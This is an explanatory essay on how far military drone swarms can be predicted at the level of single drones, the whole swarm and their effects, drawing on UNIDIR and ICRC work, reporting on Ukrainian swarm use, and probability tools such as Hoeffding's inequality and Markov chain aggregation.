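# Predicting a drone swarm as a whole when its individual drones cannot be predicted

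## Swarms and the levels at which they can be predicted

A drone swarm is a group of flying robots that coordinate with one another on a shared task, while people direct the group rather than each robot. The idea comes from animals such as ants. A single ant is almost blind and not very capable, but a colony can forage and drag home prey far larger than any ant, without any ant directing the work. Swarm robotics is the engineering field that applies this idea to groups of fairly simple robots, which can together search an area or guard a perimeter. Each robot, or unit, runs its own copy of the program and acts on what it senses around it.

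Armed forces want swarms for searching large areas and for overwhelming air defences with large numbers of drones. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under a UN treaty, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, and their main concern about swarms is control. *Swarm Robotics* (Ekelhof and Persi Paoli, 2020), a study for the UN's disarmament research institute UNIDIR, reports the argument that a swarm is inherently unpredictable, so people cannot control it in any meaningful way. This argument conflates predicting what each drone will do, what the swarm will do, and what will happen to the people underneath it. People often cannot predict what a particular drone will do next, but they may still be able to predict what the swarm will do.

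### What makes a group of drones a swarm

The term "drone swarm" has no agreed definition. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli's working definition is a set of robots that coordinate their actions to pursue a goal collectively. Some experts accept two robots as a swarm and others require at least 40, but what matters is that the robots respond to one another.

Intel's light show at the 2018 Winter Olympics fails that test, although it involved 1,218 drones. An external computer commanded each drone to follow a preplanned flight path. If one had dropped out, the others would have kept to their paths and left a hole in the picture.

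Militarnyi's *Drone Swarms* (2026), an analysis from a Ukrainian defence outlet, makes the same distinction for weapons. It classes a hundred drones launched together along pre-programmed routes as a large salvo, and puts Russia's mass Shahed attacks in this category. A group is much closer to a swarm if its drones exchange information and reassign targets after losses. Drones that fly synchronised plans without communicating can also look much like a swarm from the ground. In Operation Spiderweb, in June 2025, Ukraine struck Russian bomber bases with 117 drones, and according to Militarnyi all the coordination came from the human plan.

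Vega and Nowzari (2025) report in *Classifying Emergence in Robot Swarms* that engineers tend to call a drone light show a swarm because the group succeeds in forming the image, while biologists and psychologists firmly reject the label because of how the image is formed. Vega and Nowzari side with the biologists, and anyone interested in prediction probably should too. Every drone's path in a light show is written before take-off, so the forecast for the group is just the collection of those paths, whereas a swarm has no such collection. When the US Air Force began testing Perdix, a swarm of 103 very small drones released from a military aircraft, planners asked for a flight plan for each drone, but none existed because the drones worked out their paths in the air. According to Ekelhof and Persi Paoli, the planners had to get used to asking for a "box" of airspace instead.

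### Control architectures and coordination methods

A swarm still takes orders from people. Its control architecture determines how an order reaches the units, and Ekelhof and Persi Paoli describe four common architectures.

Under centralized control, one robot receives the human command and instructs all the others, much as an air traffic control centre instructs pilots. The other robots do not work with each other directly. Losing the controller can cripple the swarm unless the design lets another robot take over, such as the one with the lowest tail number or the one flying highest.

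Hierarchical control spreads that job over several "squad leaders", each of which passes instructions to its own group. This arrangement holds up better when communications fail, but it suits small groups best because passing instructions down takes longer as the swarm grows.

With ensemble-level control, the operator broadcasts one command to the whole swarm, and each unit determines how to carry it out. No single loss can stop the swarm, and the method needs little bandwidth, but the operator cannot necessarily foresee specific actions.

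Under behavioural control, every unit has the same library of pre-programmed behaviours, and the operator picks one, such as "search". This resembles an army's standing procedures, which make soldiers' responses to familiar situations predictable even though nobody knows what situation will come up. It works less well in situations nobody wrote a behaviour for.

Once the order arrives, the units can divide the work in several ways. In the leader-follower method, one unit leads and the others keep formation on it, though a leader can also assign separate tasks. With consensus algorithms, the units exchange messages until they agree on an answer by a vote or an auction. In an auction for a target, the closest drone with the right payload might win.

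A utility function is a formula that scores possible outcomes. People supply the formula, and the swarm uses it to compare the drawbacks and benefits of its options and takes the one with the highest score. In one proposal, a swarm would watch for fast attack boats near a warship and score every action by how much it reduces the expected damage to the ship.

Emergent coordination needs no explicit messages because each unit reacts to what the others are doing, as starlings do in a flock. Designers can combine all of these methods in one swarm, for example by using consensus to share data and a leader to set the route.

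### Emergent behaviour

Emergent behaviour is a group-wide pattern that arises from interactions between units and is not written into any unit's program. The usual example is a flock of birds turning together. Vega and Nowzari sort emergence into three kinds, following the philosopher Mark Bedau. In nominal emergence, the link between the parts and the whole is plain, as in a clock. In weak emergence, as in starling flocks and schools of fish, the whole clearly comes from the parts, but it is hard to see how. Strong emergence would produce a whole that nobody could reduce to its parts even in principle, and consciousness is the standard candidate. For robot swarms, the question is whether the emergence is nominal or weak.

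Many writers tie emergence to surprise, so whether a pattern counts as emergent depends on what the observer can see and already knows about the system. Vega and Nowzari largely agree and call the concept ultimately subjective. They note that if emergence means surprise, predicting it is a contradiction, and the only way to learn what a swarm will do is to run a simulation and watch. Other researchers call a pattern emergent if it is new in kind compared with the parts, regardless of what the observer knows, so surprise alone is not enough.

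For forecasting, it seems better to define emergent behaviour by the interactions that produce it. Under this definition, a behaviour can be both emergent and predictable. An engineer who has simulated the same flocking rule ten thousand times is no longer surprised by the flock, but the flock still results from the same interactions.

A swarm is predictable as a whole only if something in its design or use makes it so. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli write that under emergent coordination, predicting the collective becomes "incredibly difficult", even when designers know exactly what each unit can do. They found no general method for deriving group behaviour from individual rules.

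### Why a single drone is hard to predict

Each drone in a swarm acts on what its own sensors detect, and the operator lacks most of that information. A tree can hide a vehicle from one drone but not from another 50 metres away, so the two act differently despite running identical programs. The surroundings also change during the flight as the wind shifts, vehicles move, or an enemy starts jamming the radio.

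A drone's path also depends on its neighbours. If one drone's battery runs low and another takes over its task, the second drone's path changes for a reason unrelated to anything it sensed itself. Its new path then affects the drones around it. Forecasting one drone far ahead would therefore require forecasting all the drones near it and what each of them will sense.

Designers sometimes add randomness on purpose. A drone that picks its next heading partly by chance is less likely to get stuck repeating the same loop and is harder for a defender to anticipate. *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision*, a 2026 commentary from the London defence institute RUSI, names the ability to send groups of "unpredictably routed" vehicles across a battlefield as one of the technology's attractions.

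### Military swarms in 2025 and 2026

Robotic swarms were not yet operational in 2020, according to Ekelhof and Persi Paoli, but they have since been used in combat. In September 2025 The Wall Street Journal's *AI-Powered Drone Swarms Have Now Entered the Battlefield* reported that Ukrainian forces had been making swarm attacks for much of the preceding year, with software from the Ukrainian company Swarmer. Analysts called this the first known routine use of swarm technology in combat. One officer's unit had used the software more than a hundred times, usually with three drones. Other units had flown up to eight drones at once, and the company had tested the software with 25.

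A common mission sends one reconnaissance drone and two bombers against a trench. The operator chooses the zone to search and gives the command to engage when the drones spot an enemy position. The reconnaissance drone maps a route for the bombers, and the drones' software then selects which bomber releases its bombs and when. *Ukrainian forces using drone swarms that autonomously locate and strike targets* (Cherevko, 2025) summarises the same report and mentions that, at one stage of the software's development, the drones exchanged so much information that they overloaded their own network.

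The reporting leaves unclear when a person orders the attack, which matters a good deal. "The command to engage when it is spotted" could mean that a person looks at the position and then orders the attack, or that the order comes first and covers whatever the drones find. Fink and Westlake (2026), in *NATO Drones*, describe a procedure in which the operator confirms the target and makes the final decision, while software works out which drone is best placed to continue. They develop these systems and have an obvious interest in describing them that way. Their figure of more than 100,000 combat missions supported by Swarmer's software since April 2024 does not show how many of those missions involved drones coordinating with each other.

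In other systems, people make more of the decisions. InternetUA's *Bloomberg* (2026) relays Bloomberg's account of a demonstration in Maryland by the company Auterion, where an operator marked five aim points on a tank and pressed one button. Five drones then flew the last 200 metres on their own, each locked on to its own patch of the image. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Multi-drone control* (2026) describes a cargo system in which the operator marks an area on a map, software calculates all the routes, and the operator flies each drone by hand for the final minutes. This cargo system lets one operator control a group, but there is little sign that the drones coordinate among themselves. The same may be true of the US programme in Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026).

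RUSI describes most current technology as "single operator, multi-platform" and holds that swarms have not been used on any meaningful scale in Ukraine. Militarnyi agrees about the scale but says Swarmer's system shows elements of real swarm behaviour. The two accounts are largely compatible. Small swarms have been in regular combat use since about 2024, but nobody has publicly shown hundreds of drones coordinating in battle.

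### Three levels of prediction

Unit-level predictability is how well one can say in advance what a particular unit will do, where and when. It is poor in the trench attack, where the operator does not know which bomber will release first.

Collective-level predictability is how well one can say what the swarm as a whole will do, such as how much of an area it covers or how many units finish the task. It can be high while unit-level predictability is low, and an example from Vega and Nowzari helps to show why. Six robots circle a common centre. An observer who sees only their positions computes two summary numbers, the average speed and a measure of how round the ring is:

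(largest distance from the centre − smallest distance) ÷ smallest distance

For a perfect ring this is 0. If it is 0 and the average speed is above 0, the group is "milling". If two of the robots then swap places, a forecast of their individual positions is wrong, but the forecast "milling" is still right. Many different arrangements of the units fit the same description of the group, so a forecaster can be correct about the group without knowing the arrangement.

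Predictability of effects is how well one can foresee what using the swarm will do to people and objects. It depends on things outside the swarm, such as who is in the trench when the bombs fall. Fink and Westlake argue from the developers' side that a system that navigates perfectly but hits the wrong target has failed, and that good autonomy does not make up for bad intelligence.

An invented swarm of 100 drones searches a fixed area for 30 minutes. That is far more drones than anyone has reported in a coordinated combat attack, though about as many as in the Perdix trial. Each drone completes its task with probability 0.9 and attacks a wrong object with probability 0.001 per flight. The designer can say only that any particular drone will probably finish, and will be wrong one time in ten. The designer may be able to predict much more firmly how many of the 100 will finish, depending on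 whether the drones fail separately or together, which the two probabilities don't show. Neither probability measures the effects, since the chance of attacking a wrong object would be 0.001 whether the object was a burnt-out truck or a bus full of people.

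## Technical predictability, operational predictability and understandability

The two probabilities in the 100-drone example would have to come from testing, and relying on them means assuming that the drones will perform as well on the mission as they did on the test range. Even if they do, the operator still cannot say where drone 37 will be in ten minutes. People use "predictable" to mean that the drones will perform as well as they did in testing or that the operator can foresee what a particular drone will do, and sometimes also to mean that someone can explain what the swarm did.

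UNIDIR published a study of these terms, Arthur Holland Michel's *The Black Box, Unlocked*, in September 2020. According to UNIDIR's *Mystery Machines* (2020), which announced the study, there was still "significant ambiguity" about what it means for an intelligent system to be predictable or understandable. In a later catalogue of its work, UNIDIR (2023) says people usually demand that AI do what they expect, and for intelligible reasons. A swarm can meet either of these demands without meeting the other.

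### Performance, actions and effects

Technical predictability is how consistent a system's performance is with its performance in testing. If the drones finished 90% of their tasks in testing and finish 90% over the real search area, their technical predictability is high. It would be just as high if they had finished 40% in both places, because the measure does not depend on how good the performance is.

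Operational predictability is how well people can anticipate a system's specific actions in a real deployment, such as where a drone turns and when it releases a bomb. Holland Michel treats predicting the effects of a deployment as a further task. An operator may know that a drone will bomb a particular truck at noon without knowing that the truck is full of fuel and parked beside a clinic. Conversely, an operator can be fairly sure that a swarm over an empty stretch of sea will hurt no civilians without being able to predict any drone's turns.

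### Why a drone that works perfectly is still hard to forecast

Suppose engineers removed every fault from the 100 drones, so that each one detects every vehicle it passes, never mistakes one object for another, and always hands over its task before its battery runs out. The drones would then be as technically predictable as possible. But the operator sent them because nobody knew where the vehicles were. Because a correctly working drone turns towards vehicles, nobody could predict before take-off where it would turn.

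*Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019), a report by the International Committee of the Red Cross on the technical side of human control, illustrates this with two existing weapons. An anti-radar loitering weapon stays in the air until it detects a certain type of radar signal, then flies at the source and explodes. It may do this without fail, yet the person who launched it does not know which radar it will attack, where or when, or whether civilians are nearby. An anti-personnel landmine has an even simpler rule, exploding when enough weight presses on it, but nobody knows who will step on it.

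The landmine is the more instructive of the two, I think most engineers would agree, because it contains no software at all.

 More computing power or better training would not make it easier to forecast, because the missing information is about who will walk past.

Removing errors therefore solves only part of the problem. Taddeo, Ziosi and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence for National Security*, define predictability as the degree to which one can answer the question "what will an AI system do?" Their "predictability problem" covers correct outcomes as well as incorrect ones. They argue that even a system designed and developed without mistakes may produce formally correct but unwanted results that nobody could have foreseen when it was deployed. For example, a search swarm scored on the area it covers per minute might fly low along a main road because that is quickest. The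 program would be working as written, but 100 drones would be flying just above the people on the road.

Taddeo and colleagues recommend keeping this risk as low as reasonably practical, a principle they adapt from existing risk management, but they do not expect to eliminate it. They also recommend accepting less risk when a system supports more consequential decisions.

### The observer, the environment and the time horizon

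*UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand, 2021) summarises the earlier study as finding that predictability and understandability depend partly on the environment and partly on how well the people involved can understand the system. It also describes them as neither static nor universally measurable.

A small calculation shows how much the observer matters. Suppose 20 of the 100 drones have old batteries and finish only half the time, while the other 80 always finish. The overall rate is still 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. The Brier score is a common way to grade forecasts of this kind. It is the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, with 1 for a drone that finishes and 0 for one that fails, so a lower score is better. An operator who knows nothing about the batteries forecasts 0.9 for every drone and can expect a score of

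0.9 × (1 − 0.9)² + 0.1 × (0 − 0.9)² = 0.09

A mechanic who has read the battery log forecasts 1 for the 80 good drones and 0.5 for the others, and can expect

0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.5² = 0.05

The drones and the mission are the same in both cases, but the mechanic finds them more predictable.

Zhou, Casares and colleagues, in *Predictable artificial intelligence* (2026), build this dependence into their definition. For them, predictability is the extent to which people can anticipate the outcomes that matter, such as performance and safety, when a system, a task and a user come together. They measure its opposite:

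unpredictability = the lowest average forecasting error that any forecaster in a given class can reach

The class has a budget, such as a limit on data or computing power. A bigger budget can reduce the error, but it can't remove the part that comes from chance. If the drones with old batteries fail as randomly as a coin toss, no mechanic can expect an error below 0.05. Statisticians use the term epistemic uncertainty for the part that more knowledge could remove, and aleatoric uncertainty for the rest.

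Zhou and colleagues also argue that forecasting every action is often unnecessary. Passengers in a self-driving car cannot predict each time it will brake, but they mostly want to know whether it will get them there safely. By the same reasoning, if people need to know how much ground a swarm will search, they can forecast that instead of each drone's flight path.

According to the ICRC, a robot that functions predictably in one environment may become unpredictable if that environment changes or if someone uses it elsewhere. For example, a swarm tested over farmland might lose radio contact between tall buildings, so that drones with low batteries can no longer hand over their tasks. UNIDIR's summary of another of its studies, *Known Unknowns*, goes further and describes some failures in conflict as "both inevitable and impossible to anticipate".

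Looking further ahead can make a drone harder to predict but its swarm easier to predict. A drone flying at 20 metres per second will be within 20 metres of its present position after one second. After 30 minutes it could be 36 kilometres away, or anywhere in the search area if the area is smaller than that. The share of the area that the swarm has searched after two minutes may depend heavily on which drones went where, but after 30 minutes the drones may have covered nearly all of it whatever order they took. An earlier version of *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (Zhou et al., 2023) contains the related observation that trends over longer horizons show up at larger scales.

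### Reliability, risk and competing definitions

The ICRC's 2019 working paper for the UN talks instead distinguishes reliability, which is how often a system fails, from two senses of predictability. "Narrow" predictability means knowing the process by which the system carries out its task, and "broad" predictability means knowing the outcome.

These terms do not exactly match Holland Michel's. Reliability is close to technical predictability, but a drone that fails one time in ten on the test range and one time in ten in the field is technically predictable without being very reliable. Broad predictability covers both actions and effects. Narrow predictability overlaps with understandability because it concerns how the system works.

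The ICRC holds that all autonomous systems are unpredictable to a degree in the broad sense, because their surroundings trigger them. This can be true even if a swarm finishes 90% of its tasks on every mission, so a developer who responds with test results showing that completion rate does not address the ICRC's claim.

Wallach (2016), in *Predictability and Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)*, offered the governments at the UN talks another definition, under which a weapon is predictable if, within the task limits of its design, it behaves as anticipated and yields the intended result. Wallach treats predictability as a matter of degree that one can in theory express as a probability. Wallach's definition requires success, whereas under the one Zhou and colleagues use, a system that always fails is perfectly predictable. They illustrate this with a program that sends customer complaints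 to one of five departments and always picks a wrong one, so its accuracy is zero but anyone can forecast the result.

For swarms, it seems better to separate the question of whether we can tell what will happen from the question of whether we want it to happen, because the answers often differ. Wallach's phrase about task limits is still worth keeping, because a forecast based on a design and its tests covers only the uses considered in the design and testing.

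Wallach also separates predictability from risk, which analysts often calculate as the probability of a bad event multiplied by its consequences. If each drone has a 0.001 probability of attacking the wrong object per flight, 100 drones will make an average of 0.1 wrong attacks per mission. The expected number of injuries is then 0.2 if each wrong attack injures two people, and 2 if the drones carry warheads that injure twenty. The swarm is equally predictable in both cases, but the second carries ten times the risk, so it is reasonable to demand better forecasts before launching the swarm with the larger warheads.

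Predictability matters because a commander who can foresee an awful outcome can decide against the launch. *Spotlight Session on Autonomous Weapons Systems at ICRC 34th International Conference* (2024) includes the objection that requirements such as predictability are open to interpretation, and that focusing on them is unlikely to reduce awful outcomes. The complaint-sorting program partly supports this objection, since it shows that a system can be predictable and still be bad.

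### Predicting without understanding, and understanding without predicting

Understandability is how well a person can grasp why a system does what it does. Four hypothetical swarms show how it differs from predictability.

One swarm searches an empty, flat field. Each drone flies to the nearest strip that no other drone has claimed, and repeats this until no strips are left. This swarm is understood because its designers can explain every movement, and predictable because they can forecast that it will search the whole field in about 20 minutes.

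Engineers produced another swarm's controller by machine learning, letting the software adjust itself over many simulated flights rather than writing its rules by hand. They have flown the swarm 2,000 times over the same valley, and it has always covered between 93% and 96% of the ground. Its coverage is predictable, at least in that valley, but nobody understands the behaviour behind it, including why the drones always leave the eastern side until last.

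A swarm looking for a way across a river is well understood and still hard to predict. Two bridges are equally far away. A drone that finds a bridge reports it by radio, and the others join whichever bridge has attracted more drones so far. Everyone on the design team can explain why the swarm will gather at one bridge, and they can safely predict that it will. But their guess at which bridge would be little better than a coin toss, because the outcome depends on which drone arrives first, perhaps by half a second.

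Finally, suppose the engineers retrain the valley swarm overnight and send it into a city the next morning while an enemy is jamming its radios. Nobody can explain what this swarm does, and there is no record of its past behavior to base a forecast on.

The river swarm shows that someone who can explain the rules cannot always forecast what the swarm will do. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli found the same for emergent coordination.

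### Whether a swarm has to be understandable

The valley example shows most clearly why one might require understanding. Suppose all 2,000 flights took place in the morning, when the eastern side is in shadow, and the controller had learned to leave dark ground until last. At dusk all the ground is dark, so the drones might delay searching everywhere and cover only half the valley. An engineer who knew how the controller treated dark ground would have expected trouble at dusk, but someone who had only the coverage figures would have forecast 93% to 96% again.

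Understanding how a system works can show when its past performance will stop being a guide. It also helps engineers choose what to test next and tell whether a repair has dealt with the cause of a failure. *'Explicability' as a way to secure accountability*, a paper from the weapons policy organisation Article 36, treats opacity as a barrier both to predicting outcomes and to holding people accountable for them. The ICRC similarly objects that machine learning systems are harder to test and verify if users cannot tell how they reach their output. Wood, a philosopher who examines whether military AI needs to be explainable, notes that both the ICRC and the US Department of Defense have called for explainability.

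However, a long test record may be enough to predict a system without understanding it. Zhou and colleagues argue that people will trust a self-driving car because they can predict from the weather and the road whether it will work well, without understanding its software. They add that an explanation usually comes after the event, and that a language model can produce a human-sounding explanation that has little to do with how it reached its answer. They want a map of the conditions under which a system works well and its performance can be forecast accurately, which they call its validity envelope. Testers who had flown the valley swarm at every hour of the day, including dusk, could have drawn such a map without learning about the shadows.

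This is a good reply, but it depends on somebody having thought of dusk. It also needs a lot of flights. If a drone makes *n* independent flights without attacking a wrong object, testers can be 95% confident that the true rate of wrong attacks is below roughly 3/*n*. To show that the rate is below 0.001, they would need about 3,000 flights without a wrong attack. Thirty missions by the 100-drone swarm would add up to 3,000 flights, but drones on the same mission share weather and software, so their flights are not really independent.

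Changes to the software make the record even less useful. Wallach argues that every repaired error and every new feature can alter a system's behaviour in ways that only another round of extensive testing will reveal, and that no military can afford to keep repeating such tests on systems that are continually upgraded. Wallach considers retesting impossible for a system that goes on learning in the field. Developers report 100,000 combat missions for Swarmer's software, but these accumulated over two years of development, so they are weaker evidence about the current version than 100,000 missions flown with that version would be.

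A test record is probably enough for a swarm that runs the same software over the same harbour every night. It is much less convincing in combat, where an enemy is looking for conditions that the testers missed. Even a fairly modest understanding of the system would help there. The valley engineers, for example, only needed to know that the controller was sensitive to light, without tracing every calculation in it.

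### The 100-drone example

Technical and operational predictability can each be high or low for a single drone, for the swarm and for its effects. The table assumes that the test conditions resembled the mission and that nobody has changed the software since. Even if both assumptions hold, testing the drones one at a time would not show how the swarm performs, because hidden interactions between autonomous systems can create feedback loops and other emergent effects, as Spazian and colleagues note.

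| Level | Technical predictability | Operational predictability |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | High: each drone finishes with probability 0.9, as in testing | Low: nobody can say whether drone 37 will finish, or where it will be in ten minutes |
| Swarm | High only if engineers tested the whole swarm together; an average of 90 drones finish | Potentially high for the number that finish, depending on whether drones fail separately or together; low for the order in which they search |
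| Effects | Partial: tests can show what a bomb does to a truck and how often drones pick a wrong object, on average 0.1 times per mission | Low unless people know who and what is in the area; the wrong object could be a wreck or a full bus |

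## Averaging over many independent drones

If the 100 drones fail independently, an operator can forecast much more precisely how many will finish than whether drone 37 will. Independence means that learning that one drone has failed does not change the probability that any other will. Under that assumption, the operator can also calculate how far off the forecast is likely to be.

### Why the errors partly cancel

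Give each drone a score of 1 if it finishes and 0 if it does not, and let p be the probability that it finishes. Its average score over many missions is p. Its variance, the average squared gap between the score and p, is

p × (1 − p)² + (1 − p) × (0 − p)² = p(1 − p)

For p = 0.9 this comes to 0.09, the same as the Brier score for forecasting 0.9 for every drone.

Now add up the scores of N drones. The expected total is Np, whether or not the drones are independent. The variance of the total takes a little more work. Call the gaps for two drones d₁ and d₂. The squared gap for the pair is

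(d₁ + d₂)² = d₁² + d₂² + 2d₁d₂

The averages of d₁² and d₂² are the two drones' own variances. If the drones are independent, the average of d₁d₂ equals the average of d₁ times the average of d₂, and both of those are zero. The cross term therefore disappears, as it does for every pair in a larger swarm, and only the N separate variances remain:

variance of the total = Np(1 − p)

standard deviation = √(Np(1 − p))

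The standard deviation is roughly the size of a typical miss. Dividing it by the expected total gives the miss as a share of the forecast:

√(Np(1 − p)) ÷ Np = √((1 − p) ÷ p) × 1/√N

For 100 drones the forecast is 90, with a standard deviation of √9 = 3. For 1,000 drones it is 900, with a standard deviation of √90, or about 9.5. The exact number is harder to predict for the larger swarm, but the percentage is easier, because the standard deviation falls from 3% of the swarm to about 0.95%. Making the percentage forecast ten times as precise takes a hundred times as many drones.

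| Drones | Expected to finish | Standard deviation | As a share of the expected number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.7 | 0.5 | 19% |
| 25 | 22.5 | 1.5 | 6.7% |
| 100 | 90 | 3 | 3.3% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 9.5 | 1.1% |

Averaging does little to make outcomes predictable for teams of three drones, the size Ukrainian units have usually flown. If each drone independently has a 90% chance of finishing, all three finish on only 73% of missions.

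The drones don't have to be identical. In the swarm with 20 old batteries, the 80 good drones always finish and add no variance, while each of the other 20 adds 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 to the variance. The total variance is 5, so the standard deviation is about 2.2. An operator who assumes 0.9 for every drone still gets the right forecast of 90 but slightly overstates the uncertainty.

### Hoeffding's inequality

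The size of a typical miss does not by itself determine the chance of a very bad one. If every drone has a probability of exactly 0.9 of finishing, the binomial formula gives that chance directly, and between 84 and 96 of the 100 drones will finish on about 97% of missions. Designers rarely know each drone's probability that precisely. Hoeffding's inequality, which the statistician Wassily Hoeffding proved in 1963, requires less information.

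Take N independent quantities that each lie between 0 and 1, and call their total S and its expected value E[S]. The chance that the total falls short of its expected value by t or more is at most e raised to the power −2t²/N:

P(S ≤ E[S] − t) ≤ e^(−2t²/N)

The same bound applies to overshooting by t or more.

Suppose a commander expects 90% of the drones to finish and wants to know the risk that no more than 80% will. With 100 drones, the shortfall t is 10 and the bound is e⁻², or 13.5%, far above the 0.2% or so that the binomial formula gives. With 1,000 drones, t is 100 and the bound is e⁻²⁰, about two in a billion. Although the bound is looser than the binomial formula, it also applies when drones have different probabilities of finishing, and to partial results, such as the fraction of its strip that each drone searches.

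The "two in a billion" figure assumes that drones fail independently, so it does not apply if a sandstorm grounds half the swarm. Averaging over more drones reduces the random scatter in the swarm's success rate, but it does not correct a mistaken estimate of that rate. Suppose tests gave a success rate of 0.9, but the true rate in heavy rain is 0.8. A thousand independent drones will then produce about 800 successes, with a standard deviation of about 13, so a forecast of 900 will almost always be far too high.

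### Which drones, where and when

A forecast that 90 of 100 drones will finish is consistent with about 17 trillion different sets of ten failed drones. It also does not specify where the failures happen. If each drone has its own strip to search, the same total of 90 could leave ten narrow gaps spread over the area or, far less probably, one large gap in a corner.

The total also cannot be used to predict when any given place will be searched. A commander who needs one road checked by noon depends on the drone assigned to that strip. If the drones do not take over each other's strips, the chance that this drone finishes at all is 0.9, even in a swarm of a thousand. Averaging also helps much less with rare events, such as wrong attacks (0.1 expected per mission), than with common ones.

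Averaging gives a good prediction of how many drones will do a given thing, provided that there are many drones and they are close to independent. That is enough for someone deciding how many drones to buy or launch, but someone worried about a school inside the search area needs to know what will happen at the school.

### When a count is enough to forecast the next count

An operator may also want to know how many drones will be searching in ten minutes, given that drones keep changing tasks. If each of the 100 drones is either searching or relaying radio messages, there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible arrangements, more than 10³⁰, but only 101 possible numbers of searchers. Forecasting from the current number of searchers alone would be far easier, but it isn't always valid.

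Mathematicians treat this as a question about Markov chains, which are models where the probabilities for the next step depend only on the present state. Let P(x, y) be the probability of moving from a detailed arrangement x to an arrangement y, and sort the arrangements into groups, such as all those with 60 searchers. Banisch and Lima (2012), in *Markov Chain Aggregation for Simple Agent-Based Models on Symmetric Networks*, use a theorem by John Kemeny and Laurie Snell that states exactly when the groups form a Markov chain of their own. The chain is "lumpable" if, for every pair of groups A and B, every arrangement in A has the same total probability of moving into B:

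sum of P(x, y) over all y in B = sum of P(x′, y) over all y in B, for any x and x′ in A

When this holds, someone who knows the full arrangement can forecast the next group no better than someone who knows only the present one.

Drones that switch tasks at fixed rates meet the condition. Suppose that each minute every searcher becomes a relay with probability 0.1 and every relay becomes a searcher with probability 0.3, independently of the others. In any arrangement with 60 searchers, 60 drones have a 0.1 chance of leaving the search and 40 have a 0.3 chance of joining it, so it makes no difference which drones they are. If n drones are searching now, the expected number a minute later is

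0.9n + 0.3(100 − n)

The expected number of searchers starts at 100, falls to 90, then 84, then about 80, and settles at 75, with a standard deviation of about 4.3. *Analysis of Dynamic Task Allocation in Multi-Robot Systems* uses the same assumption in its model, where robots switch between two tasks "probabilistically and independently of one another".

The condition fails if switching depends on position. Suppose a searcher has a 0.5 probability of becoming a relay in the next minute if it is near a ridge, where its radio carries further, and never becomes one elsewhere. If all 60 searchers are near the ridge, about 30 will switch, but if they are all in the valley, none will. The same count of 60 can therefore lead to very different counts a minute later.

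One remedy is to count searchers near the ridge separately from those in the valley, but this works only if the drones within each zone are also interchangeable in how they move. If behavior changes gradually with location, a small number of zones may not be enough. *Modeling and Mathematical Analysis of Swarms of Microscopic Robots* covers robots that respond to chemicals drifting through a fluid, where the model has to include each robot's location as well as its task.

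Communication links can cause the same problem even when no drone moves. Banisch and Lima show this with three agents who copy one another's opinions, and the example carries over to three drones choosing between two bridges. At each step, one drone and another it can hear are picked at random, and the first copies the second's choice. If all three can hear each other, a lone dissenter switches with probability 1/3, whichever drone it is. If the link between drones 2 and 3 is cut, only drone 1 can hear both of the others. With every remaining pairing equally likely, the probability becomes 1/2 if the dissenter is drone 1 and 1/4 if it is drone 2 or drone 3. Knowing only that two drones favor the north bridge and one favors the south is then not enough to forecast the next vote.

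Banisch and Lima prove that, in this model, the count alone is sufficient only if every agent is equally likely to interact with every other. Drones with short-range radios rarely meet this condition, so a forecast based on counts is usually an approximation that engineers have to check.

Tracking only the average number of units in each state can be a good approximation. *Mathematical Analysis of Multi-Agent Systems* describes equations that do this, and cites work on ants in which such equations agreed with the exact random model for groups as small as ten. Even when the average is correct, individual runs vary around it. If ten independent drones each have a 0.9 chance of success, the average is nine successes, with a standard deviation of about one. *Proportional Control for Stochastic Regulation on Allocation of Multi-Robots* (2022) notes that most whole-team models are accurate only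 for very large numbers of robots, and proposes a way to control both the average number of robots on each task and its variance.

*Bio-inspired decision making in robot swarms under biases* (2025) provides a more direct check, using swarms that choose between two options. Basic equations for the fraction of robots favouring each option matched simulated swarms only in broad outline. The match became close once the researchers accounted for how the robots alternate between exploring and broadcasting an opinion. They then tested some of the predictions in 24 experiments with 50 physical robots. The researchers could forecast the group without following each robot, but they needed to know quite a lot about how the robots worked.

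### Particle robots

In 2019 Shuguang Li, Richa Batra and colleagues published in *Nature* an experiment with units that cannot travel on their own. Each "particle" is a disc that can expand from about 16 to 24 centimetres across and shrink back. Magnets around the rims hold the discs loosely together. According to Physics Today's *Robotics borrows a strategy from skin cells* (2019), a cluster needs at least three units to travel, because a unit has to overcome its own friction with the floor without shifting the others.

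Each particle measures the light at its position and broadcasts the reading to the group. The particles in the brightest light expand first, and the others follow in order of brightness. Columbia Engineering's *Robotic “Gray Goo”* (2019) describes a wave of expansion that runs from the particles nearest the light to those furthest away and moves the whole cluster towards the light.

The physical clusters had up to 24 particles, as Scientific American reported, and they travelled towards light bulbs and carried objects. The largest simulations had 100,000 particles. According to *“Particle robot” works as a cluster of simple units*, from MIT's computer science laboratory (CSAIL), clusters of up to 10,000 particles, tested only in simulation, kept moving at about half speed with 20% of their units disabled.

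An observer can forecast the cluster's direction without tracking any particular disc, but this is not simple averaging, because the discs are not independent. Losing 20% of the discs halves the cluster's speed, whereas it would reduce the speed by only 20% if each disc contributed separately. The working discs presumably have to drag the dead ones along. The discs also depend on one another's broadcasts and on a synchronised clock, and the cluster moves less efficiently if the clock is off.

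### What happens as groups grow

Averaging is easier to see in an experiment from *Coherent movement of error-prone individuals through mechanical coupling* (Pratissoli, Reina and colleagues, 2023). Small vibrating robots joined by springs had to cross 120 centimetres in a straight line without outside guidance, with ten trials for each group size. A single robot tended to wander off course and succeeded four times. Groups of four succeeded three times, groups of nine succeeded eight times, and groups of every size tested from 16 to 49 succeeded nine times.

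Individual errors largely cancelled, but only when springs connected the robots. When the researchers removed the springs from groups of four, the robots drifted apart in all ten trials. The larger groups were more accurate than a single robot but slower, moving at about 0.35 centimetres per second compared with 1.2. The success rate stayed at nine in ten from 16 robots upwards. The failed runs had badly distorted springs, a problem that adding robots did not fix.

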